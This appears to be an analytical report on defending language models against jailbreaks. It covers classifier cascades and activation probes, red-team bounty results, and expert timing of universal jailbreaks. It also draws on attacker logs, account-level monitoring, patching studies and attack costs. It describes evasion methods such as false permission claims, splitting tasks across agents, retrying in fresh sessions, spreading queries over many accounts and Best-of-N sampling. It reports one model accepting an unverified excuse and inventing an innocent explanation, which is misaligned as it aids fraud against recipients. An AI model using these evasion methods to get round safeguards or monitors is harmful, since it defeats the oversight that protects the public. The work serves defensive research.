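The joint classifier checks the request, then continues to check it together with the answer as the model writes. A question split into scattered pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts to put them together. Code words are easier to spot beside the instructions that define them. To get past the classifier, an attacker must make the whole exchange look harmless, which is harder than disguising the request and the answer separately.

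The existing input classifier also worked well on complete exchanges, so it could replace the output classifier without special training. However, it was a larger model than the old output classifier, so using it to read the answers made the safeguards about 50% more expensive to run.

### The two-stage cascade

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm in the first stage only adds some computation, so the developers can set that stage's threshold low and flag far more traffic than they would be willing to block.

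Let the larger classifier cost 1 unit per exchange. The smaller one costs about a third of that, and it passes on about 10% of traffic. The average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units.

The first stage accounts for about 77% of the cost, so making it cheaper would save the most money. Attacks that the first stage classifies as harmless never reach the larger classifier, which is a weakness of this design.

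### Probes on the model's internal activity

The final system uses a probe as its first stage. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score z. It then converts the score into a probability of harm, 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Running a probe takes very little extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

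Training a probe is harder because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with a page of ordinary chemistry. A probe trained to label every part of that exchange harmful would learn to flag ordinary chemistry too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each position in the text a weight proportional to e^z, where z is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens. If a harmless opening scores −4 and a harmful passage scores 2, a position in the opening gets about 0.25% as much weight as one in the passage. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalises a confident false alarm. The averaging keeps a single odd word from triggering the probe.

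On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing, attacks got past the best probe about 1.4% of the time, nearly matching the larger separate classifier, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, and a second barrier helps most when its mistakes differ from the first's.

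When the probe finds an exchange suspicious, the final system calls the larger classifier and combines their scores:

z = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score.

If an attacker lowers the classifier's score to −3 (a 5% probability of harm) but the probe's score is still 2 (88%), the combined score is −0.25 (44%). Fooling the classifier alone may therefore not be enough.

The probe uses almost no compute and forwards about 5.5% of traffic, so average compute falls from 0.43 units to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction. In its summary, Anthropic puts the added compute at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

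### Serious failures per query

Cunningham and colleagues ran red-team exercises against all four designs, using eight questions about weapons in each exercise. They counted a serious failure when a single attack got answers to at least six questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per million queries | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused |
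|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Joint classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | about 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest failure rate, but that rate is based on one failure in 198,000 queries, which is very little evidence. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 28 failures per million queries. Even if the system were no better than the oldest design, there would be about a 15% chance of seeing one failure or none in that many queries.

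The three designs that judge the request and answer together had 8 failures in 993,000 queries combined, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If all the designs were equally strong, a gap this large in favour of the new ones would occur about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that judging the request and answer together helps. It is not evidence that the final system, which costs much less to run, is stronger than the plain joint classifier. The 4% figure also holds only if failures are independent, and one tester may have found several related ones.

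The exercises also differed. For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and raised the top reward to $35,000. It paid less than before for attacks that worked on fewer questions, which could have discouraged people from reporting them. It also showed the testers the old questions and their grading lists, which made testing more efficient. Anthropic counted only queries from users whose requests the classifiers blocked more than 5% of the time, because some people used the free access for other purposes.

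For the final system, "no universal jailbreak" meant that no attack got it to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. In the one serious failure, the system therefore answered six or seven that fully. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system, and the person who found the failure reported working for 30 hours.

Four of the 13 attacks on the older design drew answers to all eight questions at that level, after an average of 27 hours. One of the two attacks on the joint classifier also did so, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack on the cascade that drew answers to every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a bounty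 programme finds such a jailbreak therefore depends partly on who takes part.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that a fully automated search had beaten the deployed classifiers of Anthropic and OpenAI. The search took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and about 800,000 against OpenAI's. It triggered many flags, and repeated flags would normally lead to bans, but the accounts used were exempt.

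### How long experts need

Another way to measure a safeguard is to time how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested many companies' models this way. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second system's took over seven hours of expert work and a newly developed jailbreak.

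The search for a jailbreak took about 40 times as long on the second system, but this comparison rests on one search per system. Search times can vary greatly by chance. If they varied like the waiting times between random events, two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. The true improvement could be slight or more than a thousandfold. The second system also required a new attack, which is better evidence of an improvement. The institute nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and these jailbreaks got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

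The extra protection was also narrow. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, reported that getting past the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much work a company puts into its defences. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack.

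More recent jailbreaks for cyberattacks have taken hours to find. In spring 2026, the institute took six hours to find one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. With the best one, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. Yet in every round of testing, the institute's experts found other universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours. These appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

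An ordinary attacker would probably need longer, because the testers had unusual access. For GPT-5.6, they could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, and they immediately saw how the classifiers labelled each attempt. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI also switched off some protections and enforcement so that the institute could test parts of the system separately. But if the first person to find an attack shares it, others don't have to spend those hours.

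These figures do not form a single trend. The rise from minutes to hours is for biological misuse, while the 2026 results are for cyberattacks, where many requests also have legitimate uses and are harder to block without hindering defenders. The testers' experience and access changed as well.

The results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are better but harder to compare. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. Part of such a gain can come from the choice of prompts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts written to break earlier GPT models, which puts those models at a disadvantage.

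Four private red-team organisations also attacked Astra with its safeguards on, and could see which stage of the system blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which covered both how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocked and how well the model still performed. OpenAI's own searches, which had access to the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits. OpenAI added defences against them before continuing its tests. It gave no search times that could be compared with the institute's hours.

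## Records of real misuse and real detector use

Paid testers look for difficult jailbreaks because those earn prizes, while a criminal who wants stolen passwords can use whatever works first, including a different model. Evidence of what criminals type comes mainly from logs they expose by accident and from AI companies' reports on banned accounts.

### Logs from attackers' machines

*Keep going bro, you've got this* (Cisco Talos, August 2026) analysed prompt histories and other files from computers on which attackers ran coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. A Talos researcher told Axios that the attackers had exposed the files online through their own security mistakes (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026).

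Talos found that most of the time, the user claimed to have permission and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Users said they owned the target, or the work was for a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. One fraudster saved a claim of permission in the assistant's long-term memory so that it applied to every later session.

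In another case, a person running a bulk-mail operation asked the model whether it was legal. The model objected that the messages were close to phishing because the recipients had never signed up. The operator replied that the recipients were old users of the site. The model accepted this without evidence, reversed its assessment and made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise.

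The most organised group avoided refusals by dividing the work. Its Hephaestus toolkit split each break-in among more than a dozen specialised agents, gave none of them the full objective, and used neutral words in the instructions. Talos found little or no sign of objections from the models. Splitting the work this way puts into practice the mosaic prompt that Glukhov and colleagues described in theory.

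Talos concludes that safeguards gave little protection, but its own cases are more mixed. One model repeatedly refused to keep helping a user who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs, though it had already built the basic attack tool. Another refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and declined to build a fake login form. In other sessions, that model helped the same user with password attacks once the user briefly claimed ownership.

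Several users tried again by hand after a refusal, but Talos describes no program that re-sent a refused request in hundreds of altered copies. Some users repeated that they were doing bug-bounty work, and this occasionally succeeded. One spent a long time trying to persuade a model to attack Telegram apps, then switched to an uncensored model that did it without refusing. Axios reports that some hackers started new sessions partway through a task to get past restrictions. A new session could give them another random chance at the same request, or hide the earlier steps from the model.

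These logs can't be used to estimate how common any method is. Talos doesn't report how many sessions it collected or what share of requests the models refused. Its sample also leaves out attackers careful enough to protect their files, who may be the ones most able to automate a search. All the cases involve hacking, fraud or similar work, where security professionals make many of the same requests for legitimate reasons, so a claim of permission is much more plausible there than in a request for help with a nerve agent.

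### What the companies report

AI companies can see accounts that Talos can't, and their reports do describe people rewording requests after a refusal. At first, the attempts were crude. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) described jailbreak attempts on Gemini as basic and based on public prompts. Computer Weekly reported that Google had seen only a "handful" of these low-effort attempts.

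Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) gives a clearer example. A user linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system. Gemini refused, but gave useful help when the user presented the task as a competition exercise. According to Google, the same user kept using this pretext for several weeks. An Iranian state-backed group responded to refusals by posing as students or as people writing papers.

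These users varied their requests and learned from failure, but they needed little repetition because once an excuse had worked, they could reuse it with new requests. Google points out that the same prompts would have been harmless from a real competitor, so a safeguard that checks only the text has little basis for telling the two apart.

The users in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) more often changed what they asked for. When ChatGPT refused to write malware for a Russian-speaking developer, the developer asked for pieces of code that were harmless on their own. The developer also worked on the same code across several accounts. OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave these users new offensive abilities, and it banned them based on patterns of behaviour rather than single prompts.

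An operation can continue after a model refuses to help. ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same person also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that such users may use different models for different parts of their work. One company's logs may therefore show a refusal but not the answer another model gave later.

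The more skilled attackers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) automated repeated attempts, but against targets other than model safeguards. A Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until it went undetected. Another group tricked an AI vendor's testing system into handing over its access keys. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with similar techniques, making small changes for each.

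A large number of prompts is not evidence that someone was retrying refused requests. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test exploits, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026). Google doesn't describe the prompts as attempts to get past refusals.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its September 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they "aren't typical misuse". An earlier Anthropic analysis covered a much larger set, 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. But it included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, which probably excluded users who left after one refused request.

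### Why automated retrying seems rare

One explanation is that attackers don't need automated resampling. If a claim of permission works half the time, three independent attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success, and an attacker can make three attempts by hand. Attackers can also switch to an uncensored model. The Talos cases fit this explanation well.

The other explanation is that companies notice large numbers of suspicious requests and close the accounts. Google's systems automatically countered more than 100,000 prompts from people trying to copy Gemini's reasoning abilities, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. This shows that a provider can detect at least some bulk prompting. By contrast, an attacker can test malware against antivirus software privately, which may be why the Russian group automated that search.

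Both explanations can be true. If each failure carries a 1% risk of closure, an attacker whose random changes work once in 1,000 attempts has only about a 9% chance of success, as calculated earlier, while someone whose excuse works half the time has about a 99% chance. The same monitoring would therefore stop most automated attacks of this kind but hardly affect people who use simple excuses.

Attackers may also be retrying automatically without anyone recognising it. Google found groups using tools that combine several accounts behind one connection, and scripts that register new accounts. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who worked for a month entirely on stolen access keys, mixing the traffic with the real owners' traffic. Such methods save money, but they would also make one attacker's hundred attempts look like a few failures by each of many customers.

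Providers could test these explanations with data they already hold. They would need a random sample of accounts with refused requests, including accounts they never banned, and a record of what each user did next. They could then count how many users repeated or reworded the request and how many attempts each made, and check whether users stopped because they succeeded, gave up or lost the account. Searching for near-identical requests from different accounts would reveal some of the retries that are spread over a pool of accounts.

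Comparing rates of automated retrying under different safeguards would provide a stronger test. If attackers rarely automate because simple excuses work, automated retrying should increase when a provider starts rejecting those excuses. If monitoring deters them, automated retrying should be more common on services that host similar models but don't monitor accounts. None of the company reports discussed here gives these rates.

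### Detectors in institutions

Institutions that use AI detectors can count accusations, but they often can't find out who wrote the text. In October 2025, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that the Australian Catholic University had recorded almost 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation. One nursing student waited six months to be cleared. In March 2025, the university stopped using the AI detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-software company.

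The dismissal rate covers only students whom staff had already accused, some for reasons other than a detector score, so it is not the detector's false-positive rate. The dismissals may also include students who used AI without leaving enough proof, and omit innocent students who failed to clear themselves.

Large detector surveys are more reliable for estimating overall use than for judging individuals. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that Pangram had screened about 75,800 peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and labelled 21% of them, roughly 15,900, as fully machine-written. Epoch AI's test of Pangram was consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 0.6%. At 0.6%, Pangram would have wrongly labelled about 360 reviews if people wrote the other 60,000. Removing those 360 would barely change the 21%, but a conference that punished every flagged reviewer could wrongly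 punish hundreds of people. Reviewers who used a model only to polish their own text would add to that number.

The organisers of another conference, ICML 2026, used a method that made false accusations much less likely. They hid instructions in the submitted papers that told a language model to include two phrases in its review. The phrases came from a list of about 170,000, so a person was very unlikely to use both by chance. The organisers found that reviewers who had agreed not to use language models had used them for 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, and rejected 497 papers linked to those reviewers. The method missed anyone who reworded the output enough to remove the phrases, so the true number of violations was probably higher.

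In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran the detector Pangram on about 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers. It labelled about 9% as at least partly machine-written. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles and found only five that disclosed any use of AI. They couldn't check most of the labels against a record of how the journalists had worked.

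NBC News reported in January 2026 that 43 humanizers had received a combined 33.9 million website visits in October 2025. Visits don't show how many people used the services or whether their texts evaded detectors. Some students told NBC that they had written their own work and used a humanizer because they feared a false accusation. OpenAI found a scam network using a much simpler form of evasion. It asked ChatGPT to remove em-dashes from its messages, apparently because people online had come to see them as a sign of AI writing.

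### What marking laws require

Watermarks could give institutions better evidence than a detector's estimate. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but changes that EU negotiators agreed in May gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December.

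The Act requires technical solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account cost, the state of the art and the limits of each type of content. It doesn't explicitly require marks to survive rewriting, and it sets no minimum detection rate after rewriting. Paraphrase is a known way to remove text watermarks, so a regulator could still expect some resistance to it, but a provider could argue that no available watermark survives a determined attempt. The duty has an exception for tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied, which may cover some of the polishing that causes problems for detectors.

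California's AI Transparency Act has stronger wording about removal but doesn't require marks in text. It requires providers whose generative systems have more than one million monthly visitors or users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool that can detect it. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", again to the extent technically feasible. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

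## Patching after each failure, and what each side pays

A company that finds a working jailbreak in its logs, or hears of one from a tester, can patch its safeguard so the same attack fails next time. The main objection to patching is that changing an attack takes far less work than changing a safeguard. If a request has 30 words and each word has one suitable synonym, it can be worded in 2^30, or about a billion, ways. A rule that blocks one wording leaves all the others, and a program can write the next one with very little computation.

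A patch's effect depends on its coverage c, the share of previously successful variants that it blocks. If an attacker tries variants at random, the patch multiplies the expected number of attempts by 1/(1 − c). A rule that blocks a single wording has c near zero and barely changes that number. Blocking half of the variants doubles it, and blocking 99% multiplies it by 100.

### What happened with malware

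Antivirus companies faced this problem decades earlier. They matched malicious programs against signatures, and virus writers responded with polymorphic code, which changes its form each time it spreads. Lakhotia and Singh (2003), in *Challenges in Getting 'Formal' with Viruses*, point out that no program can correctly classify every possible program as a virus or not. Fred Cohen gave the classic argument in the 1980s. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector classifies it as harmless. The detector would misclassify that program either way. Like the similar theorems about filters, this result still allows for detectors that are imperfect but useful.

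*On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (Song, Locasto and colleagues, 2007) measured how much polymorphic shellcode can vary. Shellcode is machine code that an attacker injects into a running program through a flaw. A polymorphic engine encrypts it with a new key each time, leaving only a short decoder unencrypted, typically 30 to 50 bytes long. The engine can also vary the padding in front of the decoder. Attackers knew at least 55 harmless one-byte instructions that could serve as padding, so ten bytes of it can take 55^10 forms, or about 250 quadrillion.

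The team generated 10,000 samples with each of six engines. Some engines left the same bytes in the same place in every decoder, so one signature could catch everything such an engine produced. But these bytes differed between engines, so a signature for one didn't work against another, and attackers could evade existing signatures by building a new engine. The full range of possible decoders was too varied for either signatures or statistical models to cover. Song and colleagues expected signatures to keep working in the short term and then gradually lose their value.

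Defenders also developed methods that depend less on what the code looks like. Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos scanned network traffic by running suspicious bytes in a simulated processor (*Network-Level Polymorphic Shellcode Detection Using Emulation*). However well an attacker disguises a decoder, it still has to unpack the shellcode when it runs. Other defences made injected code harder to run, for example by placing programs at random locations in memory. Song and colleagues recommended modelling normal traffic and treating departures from it as suspicious.

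Language models differ from this case in ways that help both sides. Encrypted shellcode does exactly what the original did, whereas a disguised request must still make sense to the model, and some disguises make the answers worse. Trained classifiers also generalise better than byte signatures. But a programmer can repair the flaw that let the shellcode in, while no such repair exists for a model whose knowledge of chemistry is useful for both homework and weapons.

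### Retraining a classifier from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argue for patching in *Rapid Response*. They note that people had publicly broken some of the best defences of the time within hours of release. They propose that companies watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block the whole class each belongs to, instead of trying to build a safeguard that never fails.

Their experiment covered six types of attack, including coded requests, long runs of invented dialogue, and conversations that drift towards a forbidden topic. For each type, the defence received one successful example, and a language model summarised how it worked and wrote 1,000 similar attacks aimed at a range of harmful requests. The researchers then retrained an input classifier on these attacks and ordinary requests from WildChat. They set its threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same.

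On GPT-4o and two small open models, the retrained classifier cut the success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the types in its training data. It cut the rate by 93.6% for variants absent from that data, such as Morse code in place of other ciphers.

Much of the improvement came from the generated attacks. When the researchers only repeated the original examples in training, an average of 12% of attacks across the two test sets still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used 1,000 generated attacks per type.

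Peng and colleagues also had a language model write regular expressions, which are patterns that match particular strings of text, much like malware signatures. Written from one example of each attack type, these also cut success on the same types more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on unseen variants than the retrained classifier did. The classifier had evidently learned something about each attack that still applied when the wording changed, which a text pattern could not capture.

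The retrained classifier refused slightly more harmless requests than before. Peng and colleagues warn that the true increase may be larger, because the harmless requests in both training and testing came from WildChat. A bigger limitation is that they chose the unseen variants themselves. Nobody searched for gaps in the retrained classifier, and they acknowledge that attackers who know how the method works may find some.

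Even a patch with excellent coverage helps only if the company notices the jailbreak and responds before much harm is done. Peng and colleagues assume that the company can recognise harmful answers after sending them. They suggest bounties for reporting jailbreaks, which work best if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use the same tricks as criminals. Patching also requires that the first leak be tolerable. A company can accept a few spam messages getting through while it retrains a classifier, but not one answer that by itself enables a mass killing. Many dangerous projects fall between these extremes, because they need a long series of answers and a patch can interrupt them halfway.

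### How patches have held up since

Jailbreaks that people share online seem to change slowly enough for patches to keep up. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining the detector every week on its own classifications, without new human labels, reduced the share it missed over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

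If an attack is so new that the detector labels it harmless, the next round of self-training reinforces the mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore added a second method, which separates the suspected trick from the harmful question, attaches the trick to several other harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it caught some new kinds of attack that the detector missed. The study covered only prompts written by people who weren't trying to evade the detector, so it shows that patching works against copied jailbreaks but provides little evidence about a determined attacker.

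*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, patches a small classifier that it sells to screen requests and answers for its customers' language models. When staff confirm that a new threat is getting through, they supply at least 30 examples. Other models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and check the labels. The system keeps every example that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the easy ones, and retrains the classifier on these and all the earlier examples.

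An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a less common language because the models that wrote the training examples were weak in that language. Staff then took over.

The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. Before its patch for role-play attacks, the classifier caught 97% of them but also flagged 67% of harmless role-play requests. After the patch, it caught about as many attacks and flagged only 1.7% of the harmless requests.

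The results also partly support the objection to patching. Ming and colleagues scored each version with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. On requests disguised in mathematical symbols, the original classifier scored 58. After five updates for other threats, it scored only 69, and the update for this threat raised its score to 97. Each patch covered its own type of attack well but gave little protection against the next type. But the gains accumulated, and the final version scored above 96 on all six threats in the study. Ming and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to a patch.

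Update time matters because a jailbreak keeps working until it is patched. If a new jailbreak produces ten harmful answers an hour, a 16-hour update lets through 160 of them, and a manual update lets through 400 to 900. These counts exclude answers produced before anyone noticed the jailbreak.

Automatic detection of new threats can fail altogether. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a system that updates itself when a request looks unlike its training data, and reports that it reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two update steps, although the slowest case took 38. But when Ming and colleagues tested the system on two kinds of misinformation, the requests looked so ordinary that they never triggered an update. The system in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) started with no stored knowledge and raised its detection rate from 3% to 80% after an average of 90 attack prompts.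 That delay may be acceptable for spam, but it is too long when a single leak is serious.

Fewer studies test patches against attackers who respond to them. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) built a guard for AI agents, then reran its automated attacks and let them adapt to the finished guard. The guard cut the success rate of attacks on privacy and data flows from 43.3% to 8.3%, a factor of about five. For the hardest of the six families of attack, it cut the rate from 53.3% to 43.3%, a factor of only 1.2. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison with the 15-fold cut that Peng and colleagues measured on fixed variants, but a patch's coverage depends on whether attackers can adapt to it.

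*Revisiting JBShield* covers one full cycle, in which an attacker with complete access to a published defence broke it and the researchers then rebuilt it. The retrained text detectors and OpenAI's patched cyber safeguards, described earlier, went through similar cycles. Some patches change the design instead of adding examples. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, built a joint classifier that made many variants of both scattered questions and coded answers harder to use at once.

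### Watching the account

If one account sends a thousand near-identical requests for a weapon recipe, the repetition is evidence of an attack, even if the classifier's result for each one is uncertain. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated policy violations as one reason for closing accounts.

Suppose an attacker plans 10,000 attempts, the classifier flags 90% of them, and the company closes an account after ten flags. The attempts produce 9,000 flags, so the attacker needs about 900 accounts, each lasting about 11 attempts. The automated search that beat Anthropic's classifiers with 660,000 queries would need about 59,000 accounts under the same rule, if the classifier flagged the same share of its queries.

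Banning accounts by their number of flags is unfair to some heavy users. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a person who sends 1,000 harmless requests a month gets half a flag on average and will almost never reach the limit of ten. A toxicology student who sends as many requests but triggers the classifier 1% of the time averages ten flags, and has about a 54% chance of losing the account each month. The company could instead look at the share of requests flagged, which is 90% for the attacker and 1% for the student. To get down to 1%, the attacker would have to send 89 harmless requests with every attempt, or 890,000 in all.

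Researchers have studied this kind of monitoring for longer in image recognition, where an attacker may send tens of thousands of slightly different pictures to find one that fools a classifier. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) explains that detectors based on similarity also flag harmless near-duplicates, such as frames from a security camera. Attackers can evade these detectors by adding noise to each picture, and can evade detectors that track individual accounts by using several accounts. Lee and colleagues added a check on whether each query seems to depend on the results of earlier ones, which kept false positives to at most 6%, compared with 42% for another recent system. A similar check might expose a program that rewrites a request after each refusal. It wouldn't help against Best-of-N sampling, whose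 random changes don't depend on earlier answers, so the company would have to rely on similarity and flags for those attacks.

Some monitors add up how harmful each message in a conversation seems, which works only if the individual messages contain some sign of the attack. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), such a monitor raised an alarm in 12% of 2,526 conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak and in 15% of 3,474 that did not. Many attackers had split the harmful task into polite steps that showed almost no sign of harm individually.

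### Many accounts, shared accounts and no account

Monitoring each account separately fails if the attacker can spread the work across enough accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges that its defence assumes a stable identity for each user, and suggests stronger checks of identity or payment. Organised groups have used many more than the 900 accounts in the example. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed.

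These companies wanted to copy Claude's abilities rather than jailbreak it, but jailbreakers could buy access in the same way. A provider can connect accounts using the kinds of evidence Anthropic found: shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

If an attacker hides the payment and network details, a provider can only examine the requests themselves. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested how well this works by planting 50 copying accounts among real WildChat users. Monitors that checked each account alone caught essentially none of the campaigns. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar interests caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. But the planted accounts made up 14–50%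 of the monitored accounts. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no method that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 would be 0.05%.

However, harmless users also act alike. Suppose a harmless group that behaves exactly like the attackers appears in a share π of weeks, and the monitor may raise a false alarm in at most a share α of weeks. Khilar shows that the monitor can then catch at most a share α/π of the campaigns. With α = 1% and π = 10%, the limit is 10% of campaigns. Such groups are plausible. When Khilar had a few accounts run a standard maths test, as a customer comparing models might, they set off one monitor in about 80% of weeks. For jailbreaks, the equivalent would be a safety team running a published list of harmful requests.

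A Best-of-N attack on a single request should be easier to spot than a copying campaign, since its requests all have the same meaning and the classifier flags most of them, but Khilar did not test this. Combining the two kinds of evidence also greatly improves detection. Given a campaign's size and 30% of its accounts, found for example through a shared payment card, Khilar's method identified 96–100% of the campaign's accounts.

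A business that builds an app on a model may also send thousands of customers' requests through one account, so closing it would cut off all of them because of one attacker. Monitoring also reduces privacy, because the company must keep people's requests long enough to compare them. Linking accounts requires payment, network or identity records too, and some people have good reasons to ask sensitive questions anonymously.

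Some of the accounts that companies close belong to innocent people. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. Neither percentage is the rate of wrongful bans, since many innocent users may never have appealed, and users who appealed were probably more likely to be innocent than those who didn't. The totals also cover every reason for a ban, including opening an account from an unsupported country, so the error rate of jailbreak monitoring can't be calculated from them.

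None of this applies to a model that people can download. Someone who runs a model on their own computer has no account to lose, and the developer receives no record of the requests. The developer also cannot patch copies already downloaded.

### What an attack costs

The most detailed prices for repeated attempts date from 2024. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of 100 Best-of-N attempts on GPT-4o at $9, or $8.66 in their full table. They don't state whether this covers 100 attempts at one request or at each of the 159, but only the latter is plausible. If it covered one request, each attempt would have cost 8.66 cents, enough at the time for several thousand words of GPT-4o output. Across all 159 requests, each attempt cost about 0.05 cents, including the automated judge.

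Only the easy requests were very cheap to break. The table below shows the money spent per additional request broken in each stage of the attack.

| Model (2024) | First 100 attempts | Next 900 attempts | Next 9,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $0.11 | $1.96 | $34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.21 | $3.56 | $50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $1.94 | $10.53 | $96 |

The reported costs rise in proportion to the number of attempts, as if requests were retried even after they had succeeded. A real attacker would stop retrying those requests and so pay less in the later stages. Making all 10,000 attempts to get one particular answer from GPT-4o would cost about $5.45.

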